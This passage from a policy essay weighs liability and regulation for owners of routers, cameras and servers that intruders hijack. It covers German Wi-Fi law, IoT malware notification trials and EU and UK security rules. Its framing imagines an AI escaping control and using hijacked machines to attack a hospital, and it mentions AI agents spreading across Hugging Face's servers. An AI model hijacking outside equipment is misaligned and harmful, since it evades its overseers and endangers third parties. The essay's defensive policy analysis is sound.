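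Comparing hijacked equipment to tigers has a serious weakness. When an AI hijacks a server, the AI is the escaped tiger and its developer is the keeper. The server's owner is more like a neighbour whose gate was open. Society also loses little if strict liability discourages people from keeping tigers, while computing and laboratory work benefit many people who never pay the operator. If operators were liable for all the harm that remained despite their precautions but received only part of the benefit, they might shut down equipment that was worth keeping.

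In American law, strict liability for a wild animal covers only harm from the traits that make its species dangerous, so someone who trips over a sleeping bear has to prove negligence. A similar limit would help with data centres. An owner could be strictly liable if an intruder used the centre's chips to run an AI that caused a catastrophe, but liable only for negligence if the intruder merely relayed traffic through the centre, as they could have done through any household's camera.

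## A rule that was tried: Germany's liability for open Wi-Fi

For more than a decade, Germany had a rule a little like Buterin's, but for copyright infringement instead of cyberattacks. If somebody used a household's or café's Wi-Fi to share pirated music, the copyright owner could take action against the household or café. Parliament came to blame this liability for a shortage of public Wi-Fi and abolished most of it in 2017.

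### An order to stop and a lawyer's bill

The rule, called interferer liability (*Störerhaftung*), is older than the internet. *Secondary Liability for Open Wireless Networks in Germany* mentions a 1957 case about freight carriers who might not know that their cargo infringed a trademark.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof, developed the rule for Wi-Fi. Its *Dead Island* (2018) judgment defines an interferer as someone other than the infringer or an accomplice who willingly contributes to an infringement in a way that could ordinarily be expected to lead to one. That could cover almost anybody who runs a network, so the court also requires that the person neglected a precaution that could reasonably be expected of them. This makes the rule resemble negligence, but the consequences are much milder.

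A court could order an interferer to stop contributing to infringements, but could not make them pay damages for the copyright owner's lost sales. Most disputes began with a warning letter in which a lawyer demanded a promise, backed by a penalty, not to let the infringement happen again. If the demand was justified, the recipient had to pay for the letter.

The letter could be expensive. One man took his case to the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2012), Germany's constitutional court, after his partner's adult son had offered 3,749 music files over the man's connection. The music companies dropped their claim for damages once everyone agreed that the son had done it, but they still wanted about €3,500 from the man for the letter, a fee they had calculated from a dispute value of €400,000. The Bundesgerichtshof rejected the claim in 2014 because the man had no particular reason to suspect the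 son.

### The owner who was on holiday

The leading Wi-Fi case, decided in May 2010, is named after the song "Sommer unseres Lebens". An unknown person used a private router to offer the song on the file-sharing platform eMule while the router's owner was on holiday (Künzel 2010, *Third party pirates*). The company that marketed the song's rights sued the router's owner.

According to Schweda (2010), in *BGH Finds WLAN Operator Liable*, the court would normally have assumed that the person assigned an internet address had committed the infringement, but the owner credibly answered that he had been on holiday. He hadn't deliberately helped anyone else infringe either, so he owed no damages. The court still granted an order against him because he had not secured his network well enough.

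The court faulted him for keeping the password the manufacturer had set, at a time when choosing a secure password of one's own was among the minimum standards for private computer use. It considered the router's encryption, WPA with a 16-digit password, adequate for September 2006, when the infringement took place. Households only had to use the security measures that were usual for private households when they bought the router, and did not have to keep up with the latest technology.

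A household had to meet this standard from the day it switched the network on. But the Bundesgerichtshof later confirmed that a firm offering Wi-Fi commercially had to secure it only after it was notified of an infringement, because an earlier duty could make its business too difficult. In *WLAN-Haftung* (2014), Thomas Hoeren and Sebastian Jakopp had already objected to treating households more strictly. A business usually lets far more strangers onto its network than a family does. The objection is even stronger for hijacked equipment, because a firm is much more likely than a family to have somebody who knows how to secure a server.

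### A better password from the factory

In November 2016 the court decided a very similar case the other way. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2017), an unknown person got into a private network without permission and offered the film *The Expendables 2* for download. This owner had also kept the factory password, but the court did not hold him liable because the router had come with its own 16-digit password and WPA2, an encryption method that was up to date when he bought the router. Local courts in Frankfurt and Hamburg had already accepted individual 13-digit passwords printed on the backs of routers.

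Neither owner had changed the factory password. The 2016 owner won because the court accepted a factory password that was unique to the device and long enough. Whether a household met the standard could therefore depend on the password the manufacturer had chosen.

### The presumption against the connection's holder

An owner had much more to lose if a court decided that he was the infringer, because he then owed damages too. In the Bundesgerichtshof's *Afterlife* case (2016), a film company claimed that somebody had offered one of its films 14 times over a man's internet connection. It wanted €600 in damages and €506 for the warning letter. The man denied sharing the film. He said that his wife also used the connection and that his router had a massive security flaw that could have let outsiders in.

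The film company lost. The court held that the holder of a connection is presumed to have committed an infringement there only if nobody else could have used the connection at the time. The presumption does not arise if the holder knowingly shared the connection or had not secured it properly. In either case the holder has to make reasonable enquiries and say who else had access and might have committed the infringement. If he does, the copyright owner has to prove the case against him. The husband didn't have to record his wife's internet use or search her computer for file-sharing software.

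These rules had an awkward side effect. A badly secured router could make its owner an interferer, but it also helped him to show that he was not the infringer, which was the more expensive thing to be. Owner liability for hijacking would remove some of that advantage, because an owner who blamed a security flaw would be helping the victim to show that somebody had hijacked the router. (Whether an internet address identifies the right household at all is a separate problem.)

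The courts were also fairly lenient about family and guests. In a case before the Bundesgerichtshof (2012), music companies demanded €3,000 in damages and €2,380.80 in costs from the parents of a 13-year-old. The parents won because they had told him not to share files. In 2016 the court decided that a woman who gave her Wi-Fi password to her niece and the niece's partner had no duty to warn them against piracy unless she had a concrete reason to (Mondaq, *German Federal Supreme Court confirms its previous positions on liability for copyright*).

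*Auswirkungen des aktuellen „Filesharing“-Urteils des EuGH auf das Telemediengesetz* (2018), a briefing by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), covers a 2017 case in which parents lost after refusing to name the adult child they knew was responsible. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a connection holder can't escape liability just by mentioning that a relative could have used the connection.

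### How Germany gave up the rule

Tobias McFadden sold and rented out lighting and sound equipment, and offered free Wi-Fi to draw attention to his shop (Valais (2016), in *Judgment on the case Tobias Mc. Fadden v. Sony Music Entertainment GmbH*). Somebody used the network to share Sony's music. In September 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Sony could not get damages from him for what a user had done. But it also ruled that a national court could order him to put a password on the network, and that Sony could recover the cost of obtaining that order.

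The ruling went against the advice of Maciej Szpunar, the court's Advocate General. He thought a password would not be effective by itself and would burden businesses that offered Wi-Fi only as an extra, according to Jones Day's *EU court says public WiFi providers may be required to use password* (2016). The court expected a password to deter infringement if users had to reveal their identity to get it, which is different from keeping out intruders. When parliament was considering a password requirement, Haeger, an expert from Germany's federal cybersecurity office, similarly described it as a way to make users consent to the network's terms, not as an IT security measure.

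Parliament had already begun to relax the rule in July 2016, when it extended the legal protection for companies that merely transmit data to anyone offering Wi-Fi. This left doubts about court orders and warning letters. A second reform, in force from October 13, 2017, protected Wi-Fi providers from damages, orders to stop the infringement, and the costs of pursuing either. Copyright owners who have no other way to stop the infringement can instead demand a reasonable and proportionate block, for example on a particular website or on the ports (numbered channels for traffic) that file-sharing programs use.

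The *Dead Island* case tested the reform. The defendant ran five open Wi-Fi hotspots and two exit points for Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. In January 2013 somebody used his connection to share the computer game of the same name. He had received two warning letters about file sharing in 2011, and his only response had been to tell users that illegal use was unwelcome.

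The Bundesgerichtshof made him pay €651.80 for the 2013 warning letter, because the old law still applied to it. It refused to apply a €100 fee cap meant for minor infringements. But it overturned the order against him and let the game's owner go back to the lower court to ask for a block. It also interpreted the blocking claim broadly, so that a judge could require a password or, in an extreme case, shut the connection down, although the reform prevented administrative authorities from demanding either.

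Lawyers disagreed about how much had changed. Joseph Fesenmair, of the law firm Bird & Bird, said that private owners no longer needed a password to avoid liability for other people's infringements (WIPR's *More clarity needed after German WiFi copyright ruling* (2018)). Lüthge (2018), in *Abschaffung der Störerhaftung bestätigt, Sperranspruch möglich*, warned that a block could affect an operator much as the old order had, so the abolished liability might return in a milder form. The main difference is that copyright owners now pay for the first letter themselves. They can't charge Wi-Fi operators for out-of-court costs, according to guidance from the German tourism association, DTV (2024).

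The law seems to be basically the same today. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, protects services that only transmit other people's data from liability but allows courts to order them to stop an infringement. In May 2024 Germany replaced the statute containing the Wi-Fi reforms with a new one that kept the blocking claim.

### What happened to open networks

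Germany had few public hotspots while the rule was in force. *Secondary Liability for Open Wireless Networks in Germany* cites economics ministry figures of 1.87 hotspots per 10,000 people in Germany, 9.94 in Sweden, 28.67 in the United Kingdom and 37.35 in South Korea. For a population of about 80 million, the German rate works out to around 15,000 hotspots.

The government said in its November 2015 reform bill, published by the Bundestag, that the risk of warning letters discouraged small businesses such as cafés and hotels from offering open Wi-Fi. The internet industry association eco (2014) had also blamed the law. Eco's members had a stake in the matter, but the explanation is plausible. Suppose free Wi-Fi brings a café €300 a year in extra profit. If the café has a 10 percent chance each year of a €650 bill, it loses €65 a year on average and keeps the Wi-Fi, but if the bill is €3,500,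 the average loss of €350 is more than the Wi-Fi earns, so the café switches it off.

Uncertainty about how courts would apply the rule probably did as much harm as the rule. Hoeren and Jakopp describe a Frankfurt court that cleared a hotel because it had encrypted its network and told guests to obey the law. A Hamburg court held an internet café liable because it could have blocked the ports used for file sharing, although some routers couldn't do that and different programs used different ports. Even a café owner with a good defence had to pay a lawyer without knowing whether a court would accept it.

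The comparison between countries exaggerates how much of the gap was due to liability. Britain had nearly three times as many hotspots per person as Sweden, and neither country had the German rule, so other factors clearly matter a lot. Quartz's *The unique legal concept that led to Germany's weird wifi laws* reports that, by some measures, Germany had about half as many cafés with free Wi-Fi per person as the United Kingdom, Austria or Sweden. The ministry's figures imply a more than fivefold gap between Germany and Sweden, so the two sources are probably counting different things.

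A sharp increase in hotspots after October 2017 would be better evidence that liability had been discouraging open networks. But *Top German court clears way for free Wi-Fi* (Schumacher, 2018), published on the day of the *Dead Island* ruling, reported that many businesses remained wary after the reform because they feared that EU law might still make them liable. Any increase would therefore have been gradual. Mobile data also became cheaper over the same years, which gave cafés less reason to offer Wi-Fi, so even a good count of later hotspots would be hard to interpret.

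### Whether homes became more secure

Buterin's argument depends on liability leading owners to secure their equipment, and the German experience offers very little evidence that it did. The number of warning letters wouldn't show whether owners had secured their Wi-Fi, because companies also sent letters to people they suspected of sharing files themselves. A fall in the number could mean that piracy had moved to streaming websites.

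Home networks became better protected over this period, but the liability rule may not be the reason. New routers came with better encryption and individual passwords, so a household that bought one and never looked at its settings would have met the court's standard without trying. Households also had their own reasons to keep strangers off their Wi-Fi. The court relied on people's interest in protecting their own data when it decided that it was reasonable to ask them to secure their networks.

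To find the effect of liability, researchers would have to compare German households with households abroad that used the same router models. They would also have to look at settings that owners needed to change themselves, since the factory settings would have improved anyway. Without such a comparison, the safer explanation is that manufacturers caused most of the improvement in security. The rule may still have helped indirectly, if customers who had heard about warning letters asked for routers that were secure from the start.

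### France's offence of leaving a connection insecure

France warned holders of internet connections before they could face a criminal penalty. A decree of June 2010 made it an offence, called *négligence caractérisée*, for a holder to fail without good reason to secure the connection after an official warning. After a first infringement, an authority called Hadopi emailed the holder. If it detected another within six months, it sent a second warning by registered letter. A third infringement within a year of that letter could lead to prosecution. The maximum fine for an individual was €1,500, and until July 2013 a court could also suspend the connection for up to a month.

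The first person convicted, in 2012, received a €150 fine. He said his wife had downloaded the songs, but this was no defence because the offence was failing to secure the connection. Hadopi sent millions of first warnings, and only a tiny fraction led to a conviction. In 2022 a new regulator, Arcom, took over Hadopi's work.

The French system was fairer than the German one in that households got a warning before they owed any money. But it was hardly a security measure, because a family could avoid a second warning by persuading a teenager to stop downloading films, without changing the router's settings. If an internet provider warns a household that somebody has hijacked its router, the family can't solve the problem by behaving better.

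### What applies to hijacked equipment

The best-known drawback of the German rule is the loss of open networks, but liability for hijacked equipment would mostly avoid it. A café's open Wi-Fi is useful because strangers can use it, whereas the owner of a security camera gives up nothing by locking strangers out. The 2010 holiday case and the 2016 break-in are therefore much better precedents for hijacked equipment than McFadden's shop.

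Universities lend computing time to visitors, volunteers run Tor exit points, and community groups share their internet connections. If an AI used one of these services to hide its traffic, it might not have hijacked anything, because the operator lets anyone in. A statute would need to specify whether it covers such operators. If it made them liable for whatever strangers did, many would probably stop offering access, as German cafés are supposed to have done.

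The order to stop is well worth copying. It suits a household that can't afford damages but can unplug a router, and it resembles the temporary order that C.I. Host got in Texas against three hijacked servers. The warning-letter fees are not worth copying. If the hospital could charge each of the 20,000 router owners £100 for a letter, the owners would pay £2 million, as much as the hospital lost, but all of it would go towards the letters and the hospital's loss would remain uncompensated. A free notice from the internet provider would give the owners the same information.

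The German standard of care is also a poor fit, because it depends on what was usual when the owner bought the router. This was tolerable for Wi-Fi encryption, which changed slowly, though Hoeren and Jakopp already thought the standard too vague to give owners any certainty. They also cite the legal scholar Gerald Spindler, who thought owners might sometimes have to spend money to stay protected. A router that met the usual standard when it was bought in 2016 may now have several published flaws that its maker no longer fixes, but its owner would still have done enough under the German rule.

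## Writing a duty that households and small firms can meet

Most households can clean a hijacked router or camera, but usually only after someone tells them about it in a way they can't overlook. The best evidence comes from trials with internet customers in the Netherlands and a national scanning programme in Japan. Few of the Dutch customers followed every instruction, but nearly all did something.

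### Six steps and where they fail

A household first has to notice the infection, which is hard because hijacked cameras and routers normally keep working. In May 2025 the FBI listed overheating, connection problems and unfamiliar settings as signs of an infected router, but most families would blame the first two on the router's age.

Next the household has to work out which device is infected, because the provider usually sees only suspicious traffic from the home as a whole. People are better at this than one might expect. Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues (2021), in *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications*, asked 95 customers with infections which device they suspected, and only eight couldn't name one. For 36 customers, a search engine for exposed devices also showed a device at their internet address, and it matched the customer's answer in 35 cases.

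Restarting a device removes Mirai, but the device can quickly be infected again. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) infected seven vulnerable devices in a laboratory, restarted them and reconnected them to the internet. Most were reinfected within an hour, and a home router was reinfected in less than two minutes on average.

A new password keeps out malware that guesses passwords, but not malware that bypasses the login. In 2019 a version of Mirai bypassed the login by exploiting a flaw in Domoticz, a home automation program. Households running Domoticz needed the corrected version.

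Updating would have fixed that flaw, but of the 60 customers who told Çetin and colleagues they had read a warning, only one reported updating a device's built-in software. Some owners had no update to install. *Hey, you, keep away from my device* (2017) describes Mirai's main targets as mostly old, low-end recorders and cameras that couldn't receive updates.

Replacing the device always works, but it costs money and the old one still seems fine. According to *Hey, you, keep away from my device*, owners ignored recalls because Mirai didn't interfere with normal use and they didn't want to pack up a working camera.

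### Quarantine worked and email didn't

Çetin and colleagues tested two kinds of warning with an internet provider that had several million customers. Between November 2017 and April 2018, they randomly assigned 123 customers with Mirai infections to three groups. The provider put one group in quarantine, where customers could reach only 41 websites, including webmail, online banking and security tools. Any other address led to a page that explained the infection and what to do. Customers could end the quarantine themselves by filling in a form. The second group got the same advice by email, and the third got no warning for two weeks.

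| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No warning | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Email made no measurable difference, and only half of the emailed customers interviewed remembered the email. Quarantine did significantly better than no warning, though groups of about 40 are too small to measure the difference precisely.

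The 74 percent is surprisingly high. Some people probably switched their devices off for ordinary reasons, which is enough to remove Mirai. But the laboratory test suggests that those devices should have caught it again almost at once, and most didn't. Of 97 customers the provider had quarantined in an earlier phase, only five were infected again in the following five months. Çetin and colleagues looked for an explanation but found none. A court should therefore be slow to treat a clean router as evidence that its owner did anything.

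Many quarantined customers also misunderstood the problem. About a third told the provider that they had run antivirus software on a computer, which can't remove an infection from a camera. They took longer than the others to get rid of the infection, but about 90 percent of them had done so within two weeks. Around 40 percent of all quarantined customers said they had disconnected a device, which works, though it is a crude fix.

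In 2019 Rodríguez and colleagues ran a similar trial with 177 customers to see whether people follow instructions. The notice listed five steps: identify the device, change its password, restart it, reset the router and change the router's password. Of the 50 notified customers who answered a survey, 46 took at least one step and only 12 took all five. Among survey respondents, 90 percent of the quarantined customers got rid of the infection, compared with about half of those who received no notice. The figure for email was 73 percent, but a mail-server fault had reduced that group to 11 respondents. Taking all five steps improved the chance of success, but receiving the notice mattered more. If the law required all five, about three-quarters of the notified respondents would count as careless, including many who had solved the problem.

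People who seek help may still fail to secure their devices. *Am I Infected?* (Sasaki, Inazawa et al., 2025) describes a free Japanese website that checks a visitor's home devices. Among 114,747 users, it found 171 with infections and 417 with vulnerable devices, and later confirmed fixes for 59 of the first group and 75 of the second. The true number of fixes is probably higher, since most people never came back for a second check. The researchers asked 20 users with vulnerable devices why they had done nothing. None thought the fix was unnecessary. Six didn't know how to do it, six mentioned the cost of a replacement, and four didn't own the device.

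All of this evidence may understate how hard newer malware is to remove. Japan's communications research institute, NICT, reported that infections by other botnet programs overtook Mirai infections worldwide in 2025. JPCERT/CC's *TSUBAME Report Overflow (Jan-Mar 2026)* (2026) describes a similar shift in Japan, which from October 2025 came almost entirely from foreign-made video recorders. If the newer programs survive a restart, fewer households will get rid of them by accident.

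### What small firms manage

Firms ought to do better than households, but many small ones have nobody responsible for security. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT, 2026) covered 2,112 businesses in late 2025 and found that only 34 percent had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days. Firms with such a policy may not follow it. Only 24 percent of businesses reported controls in all five areas of Cyber Essentials, the government's basic standard, which covers firewalls, secure settings, access, malware protection and updates. Among large businesses, the figure was 70 percent.

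In firms with fewer than ten employees, the owner, chief executive or another senior manager was usually responsible for security. Someone in an IT role was responsible in 3 percent of them. However, 44 percent of these firms had an outside security provider, as did 64 percent of firms with 10 to 49 employees. The survey leaves out sole traders, who probably do worse.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) called the statistics clear and insightful but said the ministry should state margins of error more plainly. A simple random sample of this size would give the 34 percent figure a margin of about two points either way, and the survey's weighting widens it somewhat. Even with that margin, a 14-day updating rule would require most British businesses to adopt a policy they don't have.

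Firms seem to respond well to warnings. Japanese internet providers report that firms act on notices faster than individuals do. The Dutch provider sent no such notices to its business customers, and their infections lasted a median of 198 hours, three times as long as those of households that weren't notified. Çetin and colleagues suspect this is because businesses restart their equipment less often.

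Quarantine can harm a small firm. Of the 137 customers quarantined across both phases of the Dutch research, 22 complained that they couldn't work, and some were running businesses on household contracts. A provider could block only the malicious traffic, or phone the firm before cutting it off.

### Scanning for weak devices

Providers can reach owners but have little reason to spend money doing so. *Modeling Internet-Scale Policies for Cleaning up Malware* (2012) cites a survey in which Dutch providers notified or quarantined only about 10 percent of infected customers, although they claimed to notify every one they knew about. Providers also miss infections. The provider in the 2017 trial relied on a security charity's daily list, which included about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers could see on a typical day.

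A provider can also warn customers before their equipment is hijacked. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (2019) studied customers whose servers outsiders could use to amplify an attack. Among those who were quarantined, 87 percent fixed their servers, compared with 76 percent of those who were emailed and more than half of those who were not notified.

Japan searches for weak devices through a national programme called NOTICE, described in NICT's *Finding vulnerable IoT devices in Japan*. NICT scans the country's internet addresses and, wherever a device accepts logins, tries several hundred simple or factory-set passwords. If one works, NICT tells the internet provider, which identifies and warns the customer. Trying other people's passwords would normally be a crime, so parliament changed the law in 2018 to let NICT do it.

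The scans find devices that an intruder could hijack but probably hasn't yet. Kasama and Murakami (2025), in *Investigation of Abuse Risk of IoT Devices with Weak Password Settings*, note that Mirai shuts down Telnet logins after infecting a device, so a password scan is likely to miss infected ones. Since 2024 the programme has also looked for infections and outdated software.

People may overlook or distrust even an official warning. A 2026 presentation from the institute, Takashima's *IoT は増え続けるのに、なぜセキュリティは追いつかないのか*, describes a test in which participants went through an inbox containing the warning email. Five percent noticed it, and 83 percent of those who read it thought it was suspicious or spam. Takashima doesn't say how many people took part, but the Dutch results support the same conclusion.

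The largest improvements in the presentation relied on a provider or manufacturer, not on households alone. After a provider for apartment buildings blocked outside access to routers built into the walls, the scans detected about a tenth as many. For another router, a corrected version from the maker and warnings from the programme cut the number of devices spreading malware from about 6,000 to 2,000. According to Takashima, providers say they can't usefully warn people about devices that have no fix.

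### Cleaning devices without asking the owner

Police sometimes remove the malware themselves. Since December 2016, American rules have let a single judge approve remote searches of hijacked computers in many districts. In April 2021 the FBI used a warrant to delete hackers' remote-control programs from hundreds of email servers. It told the owners afterwards but did not fix the flaw that had let the hackers in. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed a Chinese spying program from about 4,200 computers by triggering the program's own delete command.

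In the most relevant operation, made public in January 2024, the FBI deleted malware from hundreds of small-office and home routers. Hackers working for the Chinese government had hijacked the routers to hide attacks on American infrastructure. Most were Cisco and Netgear models that no longer got updates. The FBI first tested its commands on the same models, and it also blocked the malware from returning. But the block disappeared if the owner restarted the router, as the usual advice tells people to do.

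Companies have also done this with a court's permission. In 2013 Microsoft took over internet domains that controlled the Citadel botnet and sent infected computers new settings that let them reach antivirus websites. A Swiss security researcher objected that Microsoft was changing settings on people's computers without the owners' consent.

Remote cleaning is fast and costs the owner nothing, which makes it attractive when an AI controls thousands of devices. The main danger is that a faulty command disables a router. Owners may also reasonably dislike the police entering devices in their homes. A judge should approve only the removal of identified malware and a temporary block, after tests on the same device models. The police should tell owners promptly and pay for any damage. Vigilantes who release "white" versions of Mirai, which break into devices to protect them, follow none of these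 safeguards.

### Routers that no longer get updates

None of these measures makes an unsupported router safe for long. In May 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were hijacking old routers, many from 2010 or earlier, and selling access to them as relays for other people's traffic. The malware, TheMoon, could infect a router without a password. The FBI told owners to replace the routers or, if they couldn't, to switch off remote administration and restart them.

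In February 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to remove unsupported routers, firewalls and similar equipment from the edges of their networks, and gave them up to 18 months to do it. Agencies have far more equipment than a household, but they also have staff and budgets for replacing it.

A month before CISA's order would have been plenty of time for a family to replace its router if it knew the router was unsupported and could afford a new one, but many families don't know. It is unreasonable to expect households to find out for themselves until the law requires support periods to be disclosed clearly to buyers.

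### A duty that starts with a notice

A household should be liable for an attack through its router or camera only if it ignored a usable notice for a fixed time. Unlike the German Wi-Fi standard, this duty would cover equipment that has become unsafe with age, but only after someone had told the owner about the danger.

A usable notice would name the device if possible, explain in plain language how to disconnect it, set a deadline and give a phone number for help. It should appear on a page that the customer has to open before browsing further, because many people overlook emails or mistake them for fraud. The provider should keep a record that the customer saw it. If a landlord or provider controls the router, the notice and the duty should go to them.

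Fourteen days seems a fair time to act, because more than 90 percent of the quarantined customers in the Dutch trial were free of infection by then. Disconnecting the device, updating it, replacing it or asking the provider for help should each be enough to meet the duty. If the device needs replacing, the household could have 60 days, during which the provider would block dangerous traffic.

Owners who leave automatic updates switched on for a supported device should have a safe harbour, meaning that nobody could sue them over a hijack unless they later ignored a notice. People who install their own software should get the same protection if they keep it current, because otherwise the rule would push owners towards equipment whose software they can't change.

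Small firms can meet a slightly stricter rule. They should be liable without notice if they put a machine online with no login or a factory-set password, because those mistakes are obvious and easy to avoid. For other flaws, they should have 14 days to fix them after receiving a notice, which could also go to their outside security provider. The architecture firm that ignored two warnings would still be liable.

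### What the duty costs and what it misses

The threat of damages would add little incentive for households. Suppose an unsupported router costs £60 to replace, and there is a 20 percent chance that an intruder will use it in an attack for which the household would owe £100. Ignoring the notice costs £20 on average, so a household that thought only about money would keep the router. Quarantine is a much stronger incentive. Rodríguez and colleagues asked 37 quarantined customers about their motives, and 19 said they wanted their internet back.

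But quarantine is hardest on families who can't spare £60 for a new router and have no mobile data. Providers should leave emergency calls, medical alarms and essential public services working, and the law should offer poorer households a free replacement. If all 20,000 hijacked routers in the hospital example were unsupported, replacing them would cost £1.2 million, which would be worthwhile if it prevented at least 60 percent of the £2 million loss. Paying only for the poorest quarter of households would cost £300,000. Makers or providers could fund the replacements, though either would probably pass some of the cost on to customers.

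Undetected infections are the larger problem. If new infections arrive at a steady rate, the number of infected routers at any moment is proportional to the average length of an infection. Suppose quarantine shortens the average infection by as much as it shortened the median in the Dutch trial, from 66 hours to 26. If providers detected every infection, the intruder's 20,000 routers would fall to about 7,900, fewer than the 10,000 needed to take the hospital offline. If they detected only a tenth of infections, about 18,800 would remain. Providers would have to detect about 83 percent to keep the number below 10,000, so better detection would protect the hospital more than a stricter duty on households would.

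Some devices are infected before anyone buys them. In June 2025 the FBI warned that BadBox 2.0, the botnet whose operators Google sued, included cheap streaming boxes that arrived with malware installed or picked it up during set-up. Their owners could not have prevented the hijack, and disconnecting the box may be all they can do.

A notice is also slow compared with an AI. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's servers in less than a day. Under this duty, an owner who received a notice that morning would owe nothing for what happened overnight. Providers should therefore be able to block an attack without waiting for the owner's 14 days to run out.

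## Fining organizations that leave their systems open to hijack

A cloud company or a hospital has staff who can check whether a server has no login, so it shouldn't need its internet provider to tell it. A regulator can fine such an organization for poor security before an intruder uses its machines against anybody. For larger owners, such fines are the main alternative to lawsuits.

### When a fine works better than a lawsuit

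*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes the harm can pay for it, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run.

A company usually knows its own servers better than a regulator does, which favours liability because it lets the company choose the cheapest precaution. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, adds that lawsuits make use of what victims know about how the harm happened. But victims of an attack from hijacked machines don't know much. A hospital under attack can see traffic arriving from 20,000 addresses, but not why any of those machines was insecure. A regulator with the power to inspect the machines can find out why.

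Regulation also has an advantage over liability when a company can't pay for all the harm it might cause, or when victims might not sue successfully. Suppose a hosting company has £10 million in assets. Precautions costing £150,000 a year would cut the yearly chance that an intruder uses its servers to cause a £50 million loss from 2 percent to 1 percent, reducing the expected loss to society by £500,000 a year. Under strict liability, the company can't lose more than its £10 million, so the precautions save it at most £100,000 a year and it doesn't take them. Under negligence, taking the precautions frees the company from liability, which saves it an expected £200,000 a year, but only if victims always trace the attack to the company and sue successfully. If they succeed one time in five, the saving falls to £40,000 and the company again doesn't take the precautions.

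Shavell proposes raising damages when defendants often escape liability. If they pay one time in five, the court should award five times the loss. Here that would raise the award from £50 million to £250 million, but a company with £10 million would be no more deterred, because it can't pay either amount.

If a regulator inspects one in ten such companies each year and fines those without the precautions, any fine above £1.5 million makes the precautions worth buying. The company can afford a fine of that size.

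It is less clear which approach costs less to run. Regulators have to pay for inspections every year, even if no attack happens. Inspecting a tenth of 5,000 companies at £20,000 each would cost £10 million a year, an average of £2,000 across all 5,000. Lawsuits cost nothing until somebody is harmed, but Shavell cites estimates that legal costs then come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

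The regulator in this example also knows which precautions to demand, but a real one may not. Partly for that reason, combining regulation and liability is generally better than using either alone, as Shavell (1984) found in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. Inspectors can enforce a minimum, while the threat of damages gives companies a reason to deal with risks the inspectors have missed. This only works if meeting the minimum is not a complete defence. A cloud company that meets it should still be open to lawsuits, though a household that follows its instructions should be safe from them. Liability also compensates the hospital, whereas a fine goes to the state.

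### NIS2 in the European Union

NIS2, formally *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), sets minimum security rules that EU countries must write into their own law. It applies to 18 critical sectors, including health, energy and transport, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland referred to CJEU over cyber bill* (2026). Within those sectors, it mostly covers organizations with at least 50 employees, or with turnover and a balance sheet both above €10 million. Providers of public telecoms networks must comply whatever their size.

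The directive covers cloud companies and commercial data centres, which run many of the servers that would be most useful to an AI. But a company that runs servers only for itself doesn't count as a data-centre provider. The directive covers universities and their laboratories only if their government chooses to include them. It also exempts public bodies working in defence, national security and law enforcement, which is the kind of exemption Buterin worried about.

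Organizations must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures, considering the cost, the likelihood of an incident and the harm it could do to society. This is close to the Hand formula, except that a regulator weighs these factors before the accident. The measures must include access control, staff training, backups, handling software flaws, checking suppliers and, where appropriate, a second login step. They must also limit the effect of incidents on "other services". A regulator could therefore probably penalize a company whose neglected servers attacked a hospital, although the directive is mainly meant to keep the company's own services running.

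After a significant incident, an organization has 24 hours to send an early warning, 72 hours to give an initial assessment and about a month to send a full report. An incident counts as significant if it could cause considerable damage to outsiders, even if the organization's own work continues.

NIS2 separates "essential" organizations, such as large energy companies, from "important" ones. For essential organizations, each country's maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For important ones, the figures are €7 million and 1.4 percent. The percentage gives the higher figure when turnover exceeds €500 million, so an essential cloud company with €5 billion in turnover could be fined €100 million. Regulators must consider the damage caused when they set the amount.

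Inspectors can check essential organizations at any time, but they act against important ones only after some evidence of a breach. A careless firm in the "important" category may therefore not be inspected until something goes wrong. The one-in-ten inspection rate in the hosting example would be ambitious for such firms.

Article 20 of the directive, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV* reproduces, also requires management to approve and oversee security measures, and requires countries to make it possible to hold managers liable for breaches. If an essential company ignores a deadline for fixing its security, the authorities can seek to bar its chief executive from managing it until it complies. In some cases this may work better than a fine, because the ban falls on the executive rather than the shareholders.

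All of this depends on national law, and many governments missed the October 17, 2024 deadline. In July 2026 the European Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice and asked for daily penalties until they complied, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*. The Commission had already proposed amendments to NIS2 that January to make compliance easier, as CDE Almería (2026) reports. The directive's first formal review is not due until October 2027, and there is little evidence so far of its effect on security.

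### The British rules and their replacement

Britain's Network and Information Systems Regulations, which implemented an earlier EU directive, date from 2018. They cover operators of essential services, such as energy, transport, health and drinking water, along with cloud companies, search engines and online marketplaces. The maximum fine is £17 million.

The government's second review, in 2022, found that just over half of the operators of essential services had updated or strengthened their policies and processes since the regulations began. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the operators were reporting on themselves and a company can rewrite a policy without fixing a server. Regulators do not appear to have announced any fines under these regulations. They do fine companies that lose personal data, as when the Information Commissioner fined the outsourcing company Capita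 £14 million in 2025. But those fines come from data protection law, which does not help outsiders attacked through a company's machines.

The 2018 reporting rule also covers hijacking poorly. An operator has to report an incident only if it significantly disrupts the essential service. If an intruder quietly uses a water company's server to attack somebody else without interrupting the water supply, the company doesn't have to report it.

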